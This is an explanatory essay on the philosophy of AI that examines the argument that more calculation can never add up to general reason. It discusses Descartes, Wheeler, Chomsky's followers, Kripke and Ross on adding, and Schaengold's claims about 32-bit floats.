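# Can general reasoning emerge from more calculation? The argument that it would be like counting to infinity

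## What the counting-to-infinity argument says

The counting-to-infinity argument is an argument in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI) against the belief that a computer will be able to reason about anything once it is powerful enough. Someone who counts for longer reaches a higher number but never reaches infinity. Similarly, according to the argument, a more powerful computer does more calculation, but no amount of calculation adds up to universal reason, a single ability that applies to every kind of problem, as opposed to a collection of special abilities. Calculation here means producing outputs from inputs by fixed rules, which a person or a machine can follow without understanding them.

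Descartes had a version of this argument in 1637, and it now applies to AI. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from scaling, which means increasing a system's size, training data or computation while keeping its basic method. If the argument is sound, developers can keep scaling forever, and keep getting better systems, without ever getting a universal reasoner.

### The argument in steps

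1. Every gain in computing power is a finite step.
2. Universal reason has no limit to the situations it covers.
3. No number of finite steps reaches something unlimited.
4. So no series of gains in computing power ever yields universal reason.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction and belongs to no particular author. Several writers defend parts of it, and some of them would reject it as a whole.

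The closest parallel to the counting image is in *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, where the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski compares the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to building the Tower of Babel. He defines AGI as a machine that matches and then exceeds all human cognitive ability. The builders wanted the tower to reach heaven, and they should have seen that however high they built, there would always be more height above. Dembski uses the story mainly to make a point about hubris, and he promises a separate argument that the mind is not a mechanism. Still, the story matches steps 1 and 3 of the counting argument.

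Step 2 has defenders who have little else in common. According to Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, the theme of physicist David Deutsch's book is that reason's capacity to explain things and solve problems is universal and unlimited. William Briggs makes a different argument in *Machines Can't Learn (Universals)*. Anyone who sees that A must be greater than C, given that A is greater than B and B is greater than C, has grasped something true at all times and places, and Briggs counts that as an experience of the infinite. He thinks an abacus can have no such experience, and he extends the point to machines generally.

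Deutsch, however, argues in a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything the laws of physics require physical objects to do, and brains are physical objects. He also thinks an AGI would differ in kind from every other program, so nobody will get one by making a smarter chatbot. One can therefore hold that reason is unlimited and that more computing power alone will not produce it, and still think that machines could reason.

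### Is generality a size?

Steps 1 and 3 are hard to fault. If a machine has a finite amount of computing power and gains a finite amount *k* times, the total is finite whatever *k* is. The same is true of doubling, since *k* doublings make the machine 2<sup>*k*</sup> times as powerful, and 2<sup>*k*</sup> is also finite. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, ... has no upper bound, but no term is nearer to infinity than any other, because the remaining distance is always infinite.

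So the inference is sound for sizes. If universal reason were an infinite quantity of something that computers have in finite quantities, no upgrade would supply it. But steps 1 and 3 concern quantities such as operations per second or bytes of memory, while step 2 concerns the range of situations that an ability covers. The argument therefore depends on a further premise, missing from the four steps, that a machine with finite computing power can cover only finitely many situations.

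The missing premise is true of a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each expected input with an output and has no output for any other input. A table of sums for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries, but none for 1,000 plus 1. A table that covers numbers of up to six digits has a trillion entries and still leaves out larger numbers. A large enough table can include any given sum, but no table can include them all. A lookup table's generality depends only on its size, so enlarging it is like counting to infinity.

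An algorithm, a fixed procedure made of simple steps, can work differently. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an article in Understanding AI, describes a chess program from the writer's student days. The program listed all possible sequences of four moves, scored the position at the end of each by counting pieces (a queen was worth nine points), and worked backwards to the strongest first move, assuming the opponent would also play well. It did this without a stored reply to the position on the board, and the same few instructions produce a move even in positions that no game has ever reached.

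A table could in principle hold every chess position, because there are finitely many, but no table could hold every whole number. Notes on Deutsch's ideas at NYU ITP, a graduate programme at New York University, give the example of Indian numerals, the ones now in general use. Many older systems had symbols only up to the highest number their users could imagine, but with ten digits and a rule about position, people can write any whole number without inventing new symbols.

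Counting itself shows the same thing, which is a problem for an argument modelled on counting. In *Computers Can't Do Math*, the essayist David Schaengold (2024) reports that his children used to ask how high he could count, but stopped at about six or seven, when they understood what a number is and the question no longer made sense to them. They had not reached that understanding by counting very far. Schaengold believes that humans, with finite memories, somehow take the infinite into account and that computers do not. But his example is evidence that a finite being can have an ability of unlimited scope, and that it does not acquire that ability by working through more and more instances.

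So a finite rule can apply to cases without limit, which is also the idea behind universal machines (machines that can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough memory and time). A defender of the counting argument can reply that adding and playing chess are special abilities, and that no rule does for reason what place notation does for numbers. That may be right, but it replaces the argument about counting with the claim that no algorithm could produce reason, which needs its own proof. The philosopher William Rapaport points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that no such proof has won general acceptance, unlike the proof that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem).

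Some critics explicitly make the stronger claim. A writer at Mind Matters (2019), a news and commentary site sceptical of machine intelligence, says that even with infinite data an AI could not draw inferences as good as a human's from finite data. If so, even a machine that had somehow finished counting to infinity would still fall short, so the finiteness of each step is not the obstacle.

### Four things that "more computing power" can mean

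Step 1 treats computing power as one quantity, but people who say that AI needs only more of something have meant different things. Humphrys Computing's *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI* sorts their claims into not enough speed, not enough neurons or memory, not enough data and not enough time. A slightly different division is more useful for the counting argument, which depends on whether the thing that grows is a number of stored cases.

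The plainest meaning of "more calculation" is faster hardware. On a machine a thousand times faster, the student chess program plays exactly the same moves, only sooner. It can play better if a programmer uses the extra speed to search deeper. If every position offers thirty legal moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 810,000 sequences and looking five ahead means about 24 million, so a five-move search may be impractical on one machine but easy on a faster one. Humphrys's page says that faster machines have repeatedly made older algorithms useful in the history of the field.

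Mind Matters' *Computers Are Getting Faster But Are They Getting Smarter?* (2021) argues that a computer will never be more powerful than a Turing machine, however fast it runs and whether it uses quantum effects, light or DNA. A Turing machine is an abstract model of a computer that follows a table of rules to read and write symbols one at a time. The argument is fair as a point about speed, but it would count against machine reason only if reason required something that no Turing machine can do, which is the point in dispute. *Problem Theory* (2014) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same theory. It argues that a finite universal computer and an unrestricted one differ in quantity, not quality, because the finite one can perform any single step of a calculation that the unrestricted one can. More time, a faster machine or extra external memory extends the practical limits. On that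 account, speed affects how far a procedure gets but not how general it is.

The counting argument best fits a larger store of answers. This is the same case as the table of sums, and everything said about that table holds for a store of any size. The popular form of the argument about problems instead of numbers, in which a machine handles a finite set of problems while reality keeps producing new ones, seems to be about this kind of growth.

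Training compute, the amount of calculation used to adjust a model before anyone uses it, is harder to place, and understanding why requires a rough idea of how a neural network works. A neural network is a web of simple units that pass signals to one another. In an early model that e-flux (2026) describes, each unit is either on or off and has a fixed threshold. A unit that switches on only when both of its inputs are on computes "and", a unit that needs just one of them computes "or", and an input that holds a unit back supplies "not". In modern networks the connections have adjustable strengths, called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. A training program feeds in a photograph labelled "cat", compares the network's output with the label, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the output, and repeats this with many other photographs. A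 language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. After "The capital of France is", it should give a high probability to "Paris". It produces whole answers by adding one predicted piece at a time.

More training compute changes a network's weights, which produces a different procedure. It does not make the network run faster or simply lengthen a list. The new procedure might be little more than a lookup table, or it might be closer to a rule that works for inputs the network never met in training. The amount of compute does not determine which. *Limits of Computing*, a set of teaching notes, makes a similar point about brains: whales have larger ones than humans do, and what matters is how a brain is organized. But training is what organizes a network, so using more compute for it can change more than size.

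Some objections to relying on training compute don't involve infinity. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* equates general intelligence with learning fast. It gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Human players can study how AlphaStar plays, find its weaknesses and start beating it. The essay argues that exponentially growing data and compute cannot make up for slow learning, which may require more than 2,500 times as much experience as a human needs. If that is right, scaling fails because the learning method is poor, and a better method might succeed with less compute.

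Finally, test-time compute is the amount of calculation a trained model uses to answer one question. Language models usually use it to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps that come before the answer and that the model can read back. Asked for 17 times 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. More test-time compute increases the number of steps without changing the model's weights, much as more scratch paper lets a person write out more steps. The extra paper helps a great deal if the person knows a method and can follow it for long enough without making a mistake, but it doesn't help if they know only a list of answers.

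### Universal reason and general reasoning

Step 2 is about universal reason, which may not exist. In an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker says that most accounts of AGI are either circular or "mystical", where the mystical ones describe a power to solve any problem. If Pinker is right, the counting argument may be sound without showing anything about how machines compare with people, since people would lack universal reason too.

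General reasoning is a weaker standard. It means drawing mostly sound conclusions across many fields, including unfamiliar ones. A doctor who moves into a new line of work and soon makes sensible judgements there meets this standard, even if she makes some mistakes. Writers on AGI tend to switch between the two standards. Dembski, for example, defines AGI by comparison with human ability, then faults current systems because their advances are domain-specific and not "all encompassing". The two standards are the same only if human ability is itself all-encompassing. Deutsch can consistently treat them as the same because he thinks people are universal in this sense.

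An argument against universal reason may not apply to general reasoning. Step 3 requires an unlimited goal, but being mostly right in many fields is a limited one. Finite steps can cover a finite distance, though they may also fail to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives sceptics a better analogy than counting in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, and says that whatever eventually gets us there, it will not be winged aircraft. The Moon is a finite distance away, and rockets have reached it. Winged aircraft can't because wings need air, however short the distance.

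The counting argument still has some force against general reasoning, which must cover unfamiliar cases. A lookup table has no answer for a case that is not on its list, however long the list is, so a system that only stored answers would fail even the weaker standard. Whether a language model meets that standard depends on how much of what it learned in training is stored answers and how much is methods that carry over to new cases, which no argument about infinity can settle.

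## Descartes's argument that reason is not a collection of special abilities

The counting-to-infinity argument needs the premise that a finite machine can cover only finitely many situations. Descartes gives a reason to believe a similar premise in *A Discourse on Method* (1637). He thinks a machine needs a separate internal arrangement for each thing it does, so its range depends on how many arrangements a builder can fit inside. He doesn't mention infinity here, and his argument needs only a very large number of situations.

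### The passage in Part Five

Part Five describes the human body as a machine made by God, far better arranged than anything people can build. Descartes thinks nobody could tell a mechanical ape from a real one, since he takes real apes to be machines too. But he argues that two tests would distinguish a mechanical human from a real one.

The first is a test of language. Descartes can easily imagine a machine that utters words that suit what is happening to it. It might ask what you want when you touch it in one place and cry out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he says no machine could vary its words to reply fittingly to whatever people say in its presence, which even the least intelligent humans can do. This ability doesn't depend on vocal organs, since magpies and parrots can pronounce words without being able to show that they understand them, while people born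 deaf and mute invent their own signs.

Descartes's second test concerns action. A machine might do many things as well as a person, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it had acted from the arrangement of its internal parts and not from knowledge. Excelling at one task does not prove that a machine acts from knowledge, since a clock measures time more accurately than people can with all their skill.

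Descartes then explains why these failures are inevitable. He calls reason a "universal instrument" that can be used on every occasion, whereas organs need a particular arrangement for each action. A machine would need an enormous variety of organs to act as people do in all the circumstances of life, and he concludes that it is "morally impossible" for any machine to have enough.

Some arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose the right action depends on twenty yes-or-no facts. Those facts can combine in 2<sup>20</sup> ways, so a machine with one organ per combination needs about a million organs. With forty facts, it needs about a trillion. Both numbers are finite, but no clockmaker could build either machine.

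The calculation depends entirely on the rule of one organ per action, but a programmable machine can do different things with the same parts. In the second test, failure alone cannot show that reason is absent, because people fail at many things too. Only certain failures would show this, such as handling one problem well and then failing at another that calls for the same understanding, and Descartes doesn't say how to recognize them.

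### Impossible in practice

The standard modern translation of Descartes's phrase *moralement impossible* is "for all practical purposes impossible", so "morally" here has nothing to do with ethics. Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, accepts this translation and follows the Descartes scholar John Cottingham in defending it. Cottingham cites a passage in the *Principles of Philosophy* where Descartes explains moral certainty as the kind we have about everyday matters that we never normally doubt, although they could in theory be false. Wheeler notes that other scholars read the phrase differently.

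If Cottingham is right, the argument is weaker than a proof. Wheeler calls it a scientifically informed empirical bet. As far as Descartes could judge in 1637, nobody could put enough special-purpose mechanisms into one machine, but later science could show that he was wrong. Descartes goes on to make a stronger claim, that the rational soul cannot come from matter at all and that God must create it separately. The argument about organs cannot support this claim, because matter might be able to do things that people cannot practically build a machine to do.

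### Wheeler's three types of machine

Wheeler finds three meanings of "machine" in Descartes, each narrower than the one before. A type-a machine is any material system that runs by blind physical causes, which includes the whole physical universe. A type-b machine can also work correctly or incorrectly. For example, a broken clock obeys the laws of physics as strictly as a working one, but it fails to tell the time. A type-c machine is a type-b machine that is also either a special-purpose system or an integrated collection of special-purpose subsystems, each of which acts appropriately only within its own restricted area.

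Descartes thought that every type-b machine in the actual world, including the human body, was also type c. But he thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that one might not be. According to Wheeler, this is because Descartes had left the limits of machines to scientific investigation.

Descartes's machine differs from a lookup table because its response to a stimulus can change. In his account of the nerves, a stimulus to a sense organ tightens a thin fibre, which opens a pore in the brain and lets a fine vapour called "animal spirits" flow through tubes to the muscles. Wheeler points out that the flowing spirits can alter the brain around the tubes, so the same stimulus may produce a different movement next time. A body without a mind could therefore adapt, remember and learn in simple ways. It could even begin to look for food when hungry, before reason revised or stopped the movement.

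Descartes's machines could also learn, within limits, so pointing out that modern machines learn isn't enough to answer him. He denied that any collection of such mechanisms would be large enough to match human flexibility. Wheeler also thinks the two tests are one, with language as a special case of flexible action, because Descartes mentions only action when he explains the limits of machines.

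### Could special-purpose parts add up to reason?

Wheeler considers two ways to build the missing flexibility. One is to mechanize general-purpose reasoning directly. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, an early AI program, compared the current situation with a goal and planned steps to reduce the difference. Programs of this kind don't need one organ per action, but Wheeler thinks the frame problem keeps them from refuting Descartes. The frame problem is the difficulty of working out which facts and beliefs matter in a given situation without examining all of them.

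Wheeler illustrates the problem with a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot pulls a wagon out of a room to get the power source on it, without considering that the bomb on the wagon will come too. An improved robot tries to check every side effect of every plan, but there are so many, most of them irrelevant, that it never moves. Rules of thumb about relevance seem to help, but the robot must then work out which of those rules are relevant, which requires further rules, and so on. According to critics whom Wheeler cites, AI researchers mostly avoided the problem by working in small, closed worlds where a programmer could list everything that might matter.

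The other way is to use only special-purpose mechanisms. Barbara Webb built a robot cricket whose hearing and steering respond only to the song pattern of a male of the right species. The robot avoids the frame problem because it never has to decide which sounds matter, but Descartes's original objection still applies, because a collection of such mechanisms still has to cover everything people do. Wheeler therefore sees a dilemma between general-purpose machines, which run into the frame problem, and special-purpose machines, which don't explain human flexibility.

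Descartes may have overrated human flexibility. Wheeler notes that in the standard translation reason can be used in "all kinds of situations", which in ordinary English means a wide range of situations, not every possible one. The older translation has "alike available on every occasion", which is much harder to weaken, so the English wording can't settle what Descartes meant. On the weaker reading, people have general reasoning but not universal reason, and special-purpose parts might be able to handle a wide range of situations. But Wheeler thinks this conclusion is too hasty, because people switch quickly and smoothly between contexts, and something has to select the right mechanism each time. If a general-purpose reasoner does the selecting, the frame problem returns.

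Wheeler suggests a kind of neural network called a GasNet, in which simulated gases spread through the network and change how its units behave, so the same parts can form different working arrangements at different times. Researchers had used artificial evolution to produce GasNets that controlled robots in simple tasks. Wheeler saw good evidence that GasNets could move between phases of one task, but he knew of nothing that conclusively showed them switching between contexts, where a system may have to reconsider what the task is. He calls the idea his empirical bet and judges Descartes's challenge "essentially unanswered".

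That verdict was reasonable in 2008 but is now dated. A language model can discuss a recipe and then a rental contract, even though no programmer listed the two contexts or built a mechanism for each. A model can still overlook a fact that matters, so the frame problem isn't solved, but sceptics can no longer say there is no candidate mechanism for switching contexts. The debate now has to be about how reliably this one works.

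### Free, unbounded and appropriate

The linguist Noam Chomsky turned Descartes's language test into a description of what he called the creative aspect of language use. Carchidi, in *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (2025), sets out its three conditions, which a speaker must meet all at once:

- **Stimulus-freedom.** Situations may elicit what people say but do not cause it. Someone standing in a kitchen can talk about the kitchen, about ancient Rome or about a place that doesn't exist.
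- **Unboundedness.** There is no fixed list of things people can say, because they combine a finite stock of elements into new expressions with new meanings.
- **Appropriateness.** What people say nevertheless suits the situation, and others recognize that it does.

Descartes's case rested partly on the unlimited variety of human speech, which seemed to require a soul. Chomsky's followers no longer count this variety against machines. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, explains that Descartes's contemporaries had no idea how a finite body could produce an unlimited variety of sentences, and that the theory of computation later showed how a finite system can do this. Chomsky and others therefore study the capacity for language as a computational system, and treat the free use of that capacity as something science may never explain.

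Carchidi thinks language models fail all three conditions. They are stimulus-controlled, even when they select words partly at random, because they turn an input into an output by a process they cannot choose to change or refuse. They are only weakly unbounded because they produce new strings of words, but he doubts that they pair those words with meanings. He cites their false statements, their inconsistency in following instructions, and training unlike a child's experience of learning to speak in the world. Their replies are appropriate only in a functional sense, because developers train chatbots to meet users' expectations.

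### Can behaviour settle the question?

Only some of this can be tested. Unstable judgements about grammar, for example, are visible in behaviour, and Carchidi (2024) cites experiments that found them in language models. He also reports the objection that the experimenters gave people and models different tasks. Such evidence can change as models change. No one can observe unboundedness directly, even in a person, because a person utters only finitely many sentences in a lifetime. Linguists infer it from the kind of system they think produces the sentences.

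Stimulus-freedom is harder still to assess. Chomsky argued in 1959, against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, that nobody can predict what people will say, or even name the relevant stimulus until they have spoken. That is the evidence that people have stimulus-freedom, but language models are judged by a different standard. The evidence that they lack it is that engineers know their output depends on their input. An observer who had only transcripts of a person and a model in conversation might not be able to use stimulus-freedom to tell them apart.

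*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, a 2026 preprint that develops the same position, replies that critics merely assume human speech has hidden causes. It adds that even a complete map of a speaker's physiology would not explain why her words suit the situation. Critics should provide evidence for their assumption, but failing to find a cause is weak evidence that there is none, particularly in something as complicated as a brain.

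The third condition, appropriateness, depends on the first, which behaviour cannot decide. People can judge whether a model's reply fits, but Carchidi says that this is not the relevant kind of appropriateness, because the input caused the reply. Carchidi (2024) comes close to admitting this problem when he calls the search for this creativity "nearly self-defeating" in any invention that people must prompt or direct, though he can imagine a future machine that acts without such direction.

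The preprint's examples show how far the criterion has moved from reasoning. In one, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. According to the preprint, the model was productive but unfree, and would remain unfree even if it knew that its disproof was correct. The same goes for the agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions, because people register them and a recurring signal prompts them to take part. This may be a sound account of freedom, but a system could meet the standard for general reasoning even if every answer it gave was a response to a prompt.

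### What a fluent machine does to the first test

Descartes set an easier test than Carchidi does. He said that people use words to declare their thoughts, but he argued that a machine could not reply fittingly to what people say in its presence. Because this test is about replies, a chatbot does not fail it merely by waiting for a prompt. Descartes also required only the conversation of the least intelligent people, which current language models seem to match. They sometimes invent facts or misunderstand questions, as people do.

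If they do pass the test, Descartes's prediction was wrong, since a computer is a machine. It doesn't follow that the computer has reason. Descartes could treat fitting replies as a sign of reason only because he believed that no mechanism could produce them. Once a mechanism can, the test no longer shows whether the replies come from reason or from something else. A defender of Descartes can accept all this and rely on the second test instead. If Wheeler is right that language is only a special case of flexible action, a machine could pass in conversation and still fail elsewhere, so results on unfamiliar problems would be better evidence of reason.

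### Early success and the first-step fallacy

Descartes would have denied that a machine that passes the language test is partway to reason. He observed that even the best ape or parrot cannot speak as well as the least able child, and concluded that animals have no reason at all, rather than just less than humans.

Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, objects to the same kind of optimism without relying on a soul. He takes the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who applied it to AI researchers in the 1960s. The fallacy is to treat limited early success as evidence of eventual success. Dreyfus says that climbing a hill is no assurance of reaching the sky. He had been collecting cases for decades. According to The New York Review of Books, one of his earlier books describes many in which small successes led to overconfidence.

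Descartes thought reason was too general for a machine. Dreyfus is also sceptical of machine intelligence, but he objects to the rationalist tradition that Descartes belongs to. He thinks early AI was doomed because its researchers were turning that tradition's mistaken account of intelligence into a programme of rules and representations.

His warning about the first-step fallacy is also weaker than the counting-to-infinity argument, because it shows only that early success doesn't guarantee eventual success, not that success is impossible. Dreyfus goes further and says there is no reason to think researchers are making progress towards AI, but for that he needs independent grounds for thinking that their methods can't reach it, however much they improve. Early weakness is no better a guide to the outcome than early success. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*,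 mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

The charge of fallacy is strongest when the successes are few and all of one kind, as they were in the 1960s. It is weaker against a system that keeps solving kinds of problems its builders did not prepare it for. An obstacle might still prevent the last step, but such a record would be evidence that the system's abilities extend beyond the cases they came from.

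## The argument that computers only imitate calculation

Descartes accepted that machines do some things well, such as measuring time. Some later philosophers make a stronger claim, that a computer doesn't even add. On their view, a computer that shows 4 after someone types 2 + 2 has produced the right answer without adding. If they are right, more computing power gives only more or better imitation of calculation. Infinity matters less here than in the counting-to-infinity argument, because even an endless run of correct answers would be imitation.

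### Kripke's problem about "plus"

The claim grew out of a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser, 2013) explains the puzzle in detail. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus". A function pairs each input with an output, and quus gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise.

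| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 31 and 25 | 56 | 56 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Your past answers, like the first three rows, fit both plus and quus. They would still fit both if you had worked through all 3,249 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 56. If you have added larger numbers, the sceptic can raise the threshold, since there is always a number larger than any you have used.

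You might look for the answer in your own mind instead. Perhaps you remember telling yourself "I mean plus, not quus", but then the sceptic asks what you meant by "plus". If you explain adding as counting two heaps together, he asks the same thing about "count". He wants to know what fact about you made addition the rule you were following, without disputing that 68 and 57 make 125. He concludes that there is no such fact, and Kripke says that not even an omniscient God could find one.

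Kripke thought that machines have the same problem. A calculator's past outputs fit both functions. If it now shows 5, it is malfunctioning only if it was running a program for addition, which is what is in question. One could ask the programmer, but the sceptic has the same doubt about what the programmer had in mind.

So the puzzle does not favour people over machines. In the solution that Kripke took most seriously, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, we stop looking for a private fact about what someone means. Instead, someone means addition by "plus" if she uses the word in a way that her community counts as adding.

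### Ross's argument that machines never add

In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992), the philosopher James Ross accepts the sceptic's conclusion about machines but rejects it for people. He calls a process determinate if it realizes one function and excludes every function that conflicts with it. He argues that some human thinking is determinate, such as adding, squaring a number or drawing a valid inference, but that no physical process is. He concludes that this kind of thinking can't be wholly physical.

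To defend the second premise, Ross changes Kripke's function so that the unusual results come too late for anyone to see. One of his examples gives x + y for the first 10<sup>40</sup> years and x + y + 1 after that. No machine will last long enough to show whether it was computing this function or addition. Even infinitely many outputs would not be enough, because two functions can agree on every even number and differ on the odd ones. It also matters what a machine would have done with other inputs, and no machine can do both everything it does and everything it might have done instead.

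Kripke's sceptic would say there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross says there is one, and that the machine doesn't really add; it adds "the way puppets walk". For Ross, a process adds only if it realizes addition and none of its rival functions, so a process that fits the rivals equally well isn't adding.

He thinks people are different because the whole function is present each time they use it. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing the same thing that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. She can be adding even when she makes a mistake, and even though most sums are too long for her to finish.

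But Kripke's doubt was originally about people, so Ross needs a separate reason to exempt them. He argues that if people only simulate valid reasoning, then nobody has ever given a valid argument, including anyone who argues that people only simulate it. He also argues that to deny that we ever really add, we need a definite idea of what adding is, which is itself a determinate thought.

This is a serious problem for anyone who says that all thought is indeterminate. But it doesn't explain how a thought excludes quus. A critic can also agree that people add while rejecting Ross's standard for adding. By a more ordinary standard, which both people and calculators meet, something adds if it has a reliable procedure for producing sums and would apply it to any numbers it can hold, unless it broke down.

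### Objections to Ross, and Feser's defence

Peter Dillard (2011), in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, concludes that Ross has not shown that thinking is immaterial. One of his objections is about logic gates, the small circuits that compute "and", "or" and similar functions inside a computer. Dillard takes the difference between an and-gate and an or-gate to be physical and determinate. Feser, who defends Ross, replies with Kripke's point about malfunctions. A circuit that behaves like an and-gate might be a faulty version of something else, and we can't tell from its physical properties, because the answer depends on what its designer intended.

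Dillard also suspects that Ross has confused what we can know with what is true. The machine may definitely be adding, even if a finite record of its outputs can't prove it. Feser answers that Kripke and Ross are both talking about the facts themselves. He is right about what they claim, but a claim about the facts needs more support than a claim about the evidence. The table of sums shows only that some outputs fit two functions. A machine also has an internal structure, which can rule out functions that its outputs leave open. For example, a calculator with no clock has no part that would make it change its answers on a certain date.

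Ross thinks that rival functions would remain no matter how much detail we used to describe the mechanism. He may be right, because parts wear out. A complete description of a calculator would let us predict when a transistor will fail and what the calculator will show afterwards. The function that fits this description would be something like "sums until the transistor fails, then nonsense", which isn't addition. But brains fail too, so a complete description of a brain wouldn't fit addition either. Ross would say that this is why thinking can't be just a brain process. Someone who is already sure that brains do the adding will conclude instead that a physical process can add without being perfect.

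Feser reports a suggestion by the philosopher Brian Leftow that a thought's content might depend on the brain together with its physical surroundings. Feser replies that the brain and its surroundings can be treated as one larger machine, and we can again ask whether that machine is adding or malfunctioning. He thinks that even including the whole physical universe would not settle the question. If Feser is right, no extra hardware, sensors or training data could turn a computer's imitation of adding into actual adding.

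Dillard's remaining option is to accept Kripke's solution and let the community decide who is adding. Feser thinks this is self-defeating, for Ross's reasons and for one he takes from the philosopher John Searle. The solution assumes that people know what they mean by "agreement", but the sceptic could ask whether they mean agreement or "quagreement".

Feser himself thinks that meaning something is a basic kind of state, which nobody can explain in terms of behaviour, mental images or anything else. Kripke had already called this reply "desperate", because it leaves the state mysterious. Feser answers that a mystery is better than incoherence. He adds that scholastic philosophers had a similar idea long before Kripke. Smoke is a sign of fire, but it is also a thing in its own right and might have meant nothing, whereas a concept is nothing apart from its meaning and so cannot be separated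 from it in the way the sceptic's argument requires. This describes what a thought must be like to escape the sceptic's argument, but not how human beings came to have such thoughts. Ross admits that how we abstract a shape from a particular object is beyond any known science.

Even if Ross is right, a machine that imitates addition perfectly will always give the same answers as a person who really adds and never makes a mistake. Ross's argument depends on there being no way to tell the two apart by their output. It can therefore support the claim that computers will never reason, in his sense of the word, but not the claim that there are problems they will never solve.

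### The number that a 32-bit format leaves out

Schaengold accepts the conclusion that computers can't do maths, but he thinks it has visible consequences. He imagines a first-grade friend called Saul, who gets good marks for adding single digits but then announces that 40 plus 40 and 50 plus 50 are both 67, which shows that he was never adding. Schaengold then imagines a Saul who instantly gives the right answer to any sum below a million and says 67 for anything larger. This Saul would be useful for homework, but he still wouldn't be adding, and Schaengold argues that all computers are like Saul.

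We can tell that something is wrong with both versions of Saul because they give wrong answers, but Ross's machine could run without ever giving one. Schaengold therefore needs a different argument to show that real computers go wrong at some point, and he bases it on how they store numbers. He compares computers to young children who ask how high you can count because they think there must be a highest number.

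His example is the 32-bit float, a common number format that cannot represent 16,777,217, although it can represent the whole numbers on either side. Decimals would have gaps for the same reason if you could write only three significant digits, followed by a power of ten. You could write 999, and 1,000 as 1.00 × 10<sup>3</sup>, but 1,001 needs four digits, so the next number you could write would be 1,010.

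A 32-bit float works the same way in binary, where every digit (or bit) is 0 or 1. One bit records the sign, eight record the power of two, and 23 record the digits after the first. The first digit of an ordinary number in this format is always 1, so the computer doesn't need to store it, and the format has 24 significant digits in all. Near the number in question, the binary digits are:

- **16,777,216**, which is 2<sup>24</sup>, is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. The power of two takes care of the zeros, so it fits.
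- **16,777,217** is a 1, then 23 zeros, then another 1. All 25 digits are significant, so it doesn't fit.
- **16,777,218** is a 1, then 22 zeros, then 1 and 0. The power of two takes care of the last zero, which leaves 24 digits, so it fits.

Schaengold says that a computer using only this format, when asked to add 1 to 16,777,216, would probably return the same number or skip ahead to 16,777,218. The exact answer is halfway between those two numbers, and the usual rounding rule picks the one whose last stored digit is 0, which is 16,777,216. A program that counts by ones in this format therefore does have a highest number it can count to, because it will stay at 16,777,216 forever.

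This is a fault of the format, however. If the computer uses the same 32 bits for whole numbers, it can store every one from 0 to 4,294,967,295, including 16,777,217. Software can handle much larger numbers by using as many bits as each number needs and adding column by column with carrying, as children learn at school. One gigabyte of memory can hold a number with more than two billion decimal digits.

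Schaengold knows that computers don't store everything as floats. He argues that every digital computer will still have numbers it can't represent, whatever format it uses. That is true, since its memory is finite. But he also says that the computer can't determine where the missing numbers are, so they might be anywhere, even between 5 and 6. This doesn't follow, because when software stores whole numbers exactly, the only ones it leaves out are those too large for its memory.

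People have finite memories too, and nobody can keep two billion digits in mind. Schaengold grants this, but argues that if we handled numbers as computers do, we could never be sure that there is no whole number between 5 and 6. But we can rule out such a number without searching our memories for it, because we know what "whole number" means and a short proof covers every case. That proof fits in a finite memory, just as a finite rule can apply to infinitely many cases.

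Schaengold has a better argument, which doesn't depend on memory. Asked to subtract 999,999,999,999,998 from 999,999,999,999,999, he notices that only the last digits differ and works out 9 minus 8. He accepts that a programmer could give a computer the same shortcut, but he thinks the computer can't see that the shortcut is valid. A program can check a proof that the shortcut always works, but Schaengold could say that this is only imitation too. He would then be making Ross's argument, which doesn't predict any wrong answers.

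### Will every digital mind have blind spots?

Schaengold predicts that any machine intelligence running on a digital computer will always have blind spots, situations it has no way to represent. His main example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string of letters connected with the Pokémon franchise. When he asked ChatGPT about it, the chatbot replied as if he had typed "distribute". He also mentions a training exercise in which US Marines hid under cardboard boxes and walked past an AI-backed camera.

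A memory of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, so if there are more situations than states, at least two situations must put the machine in the same state. The same is true of anything with a finite number of states, possibly including a brain. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, thinks gaps of this kind are useful. He quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that every model of the world has to ignore some things, because anyone who tried to consider everything would be unable to act.

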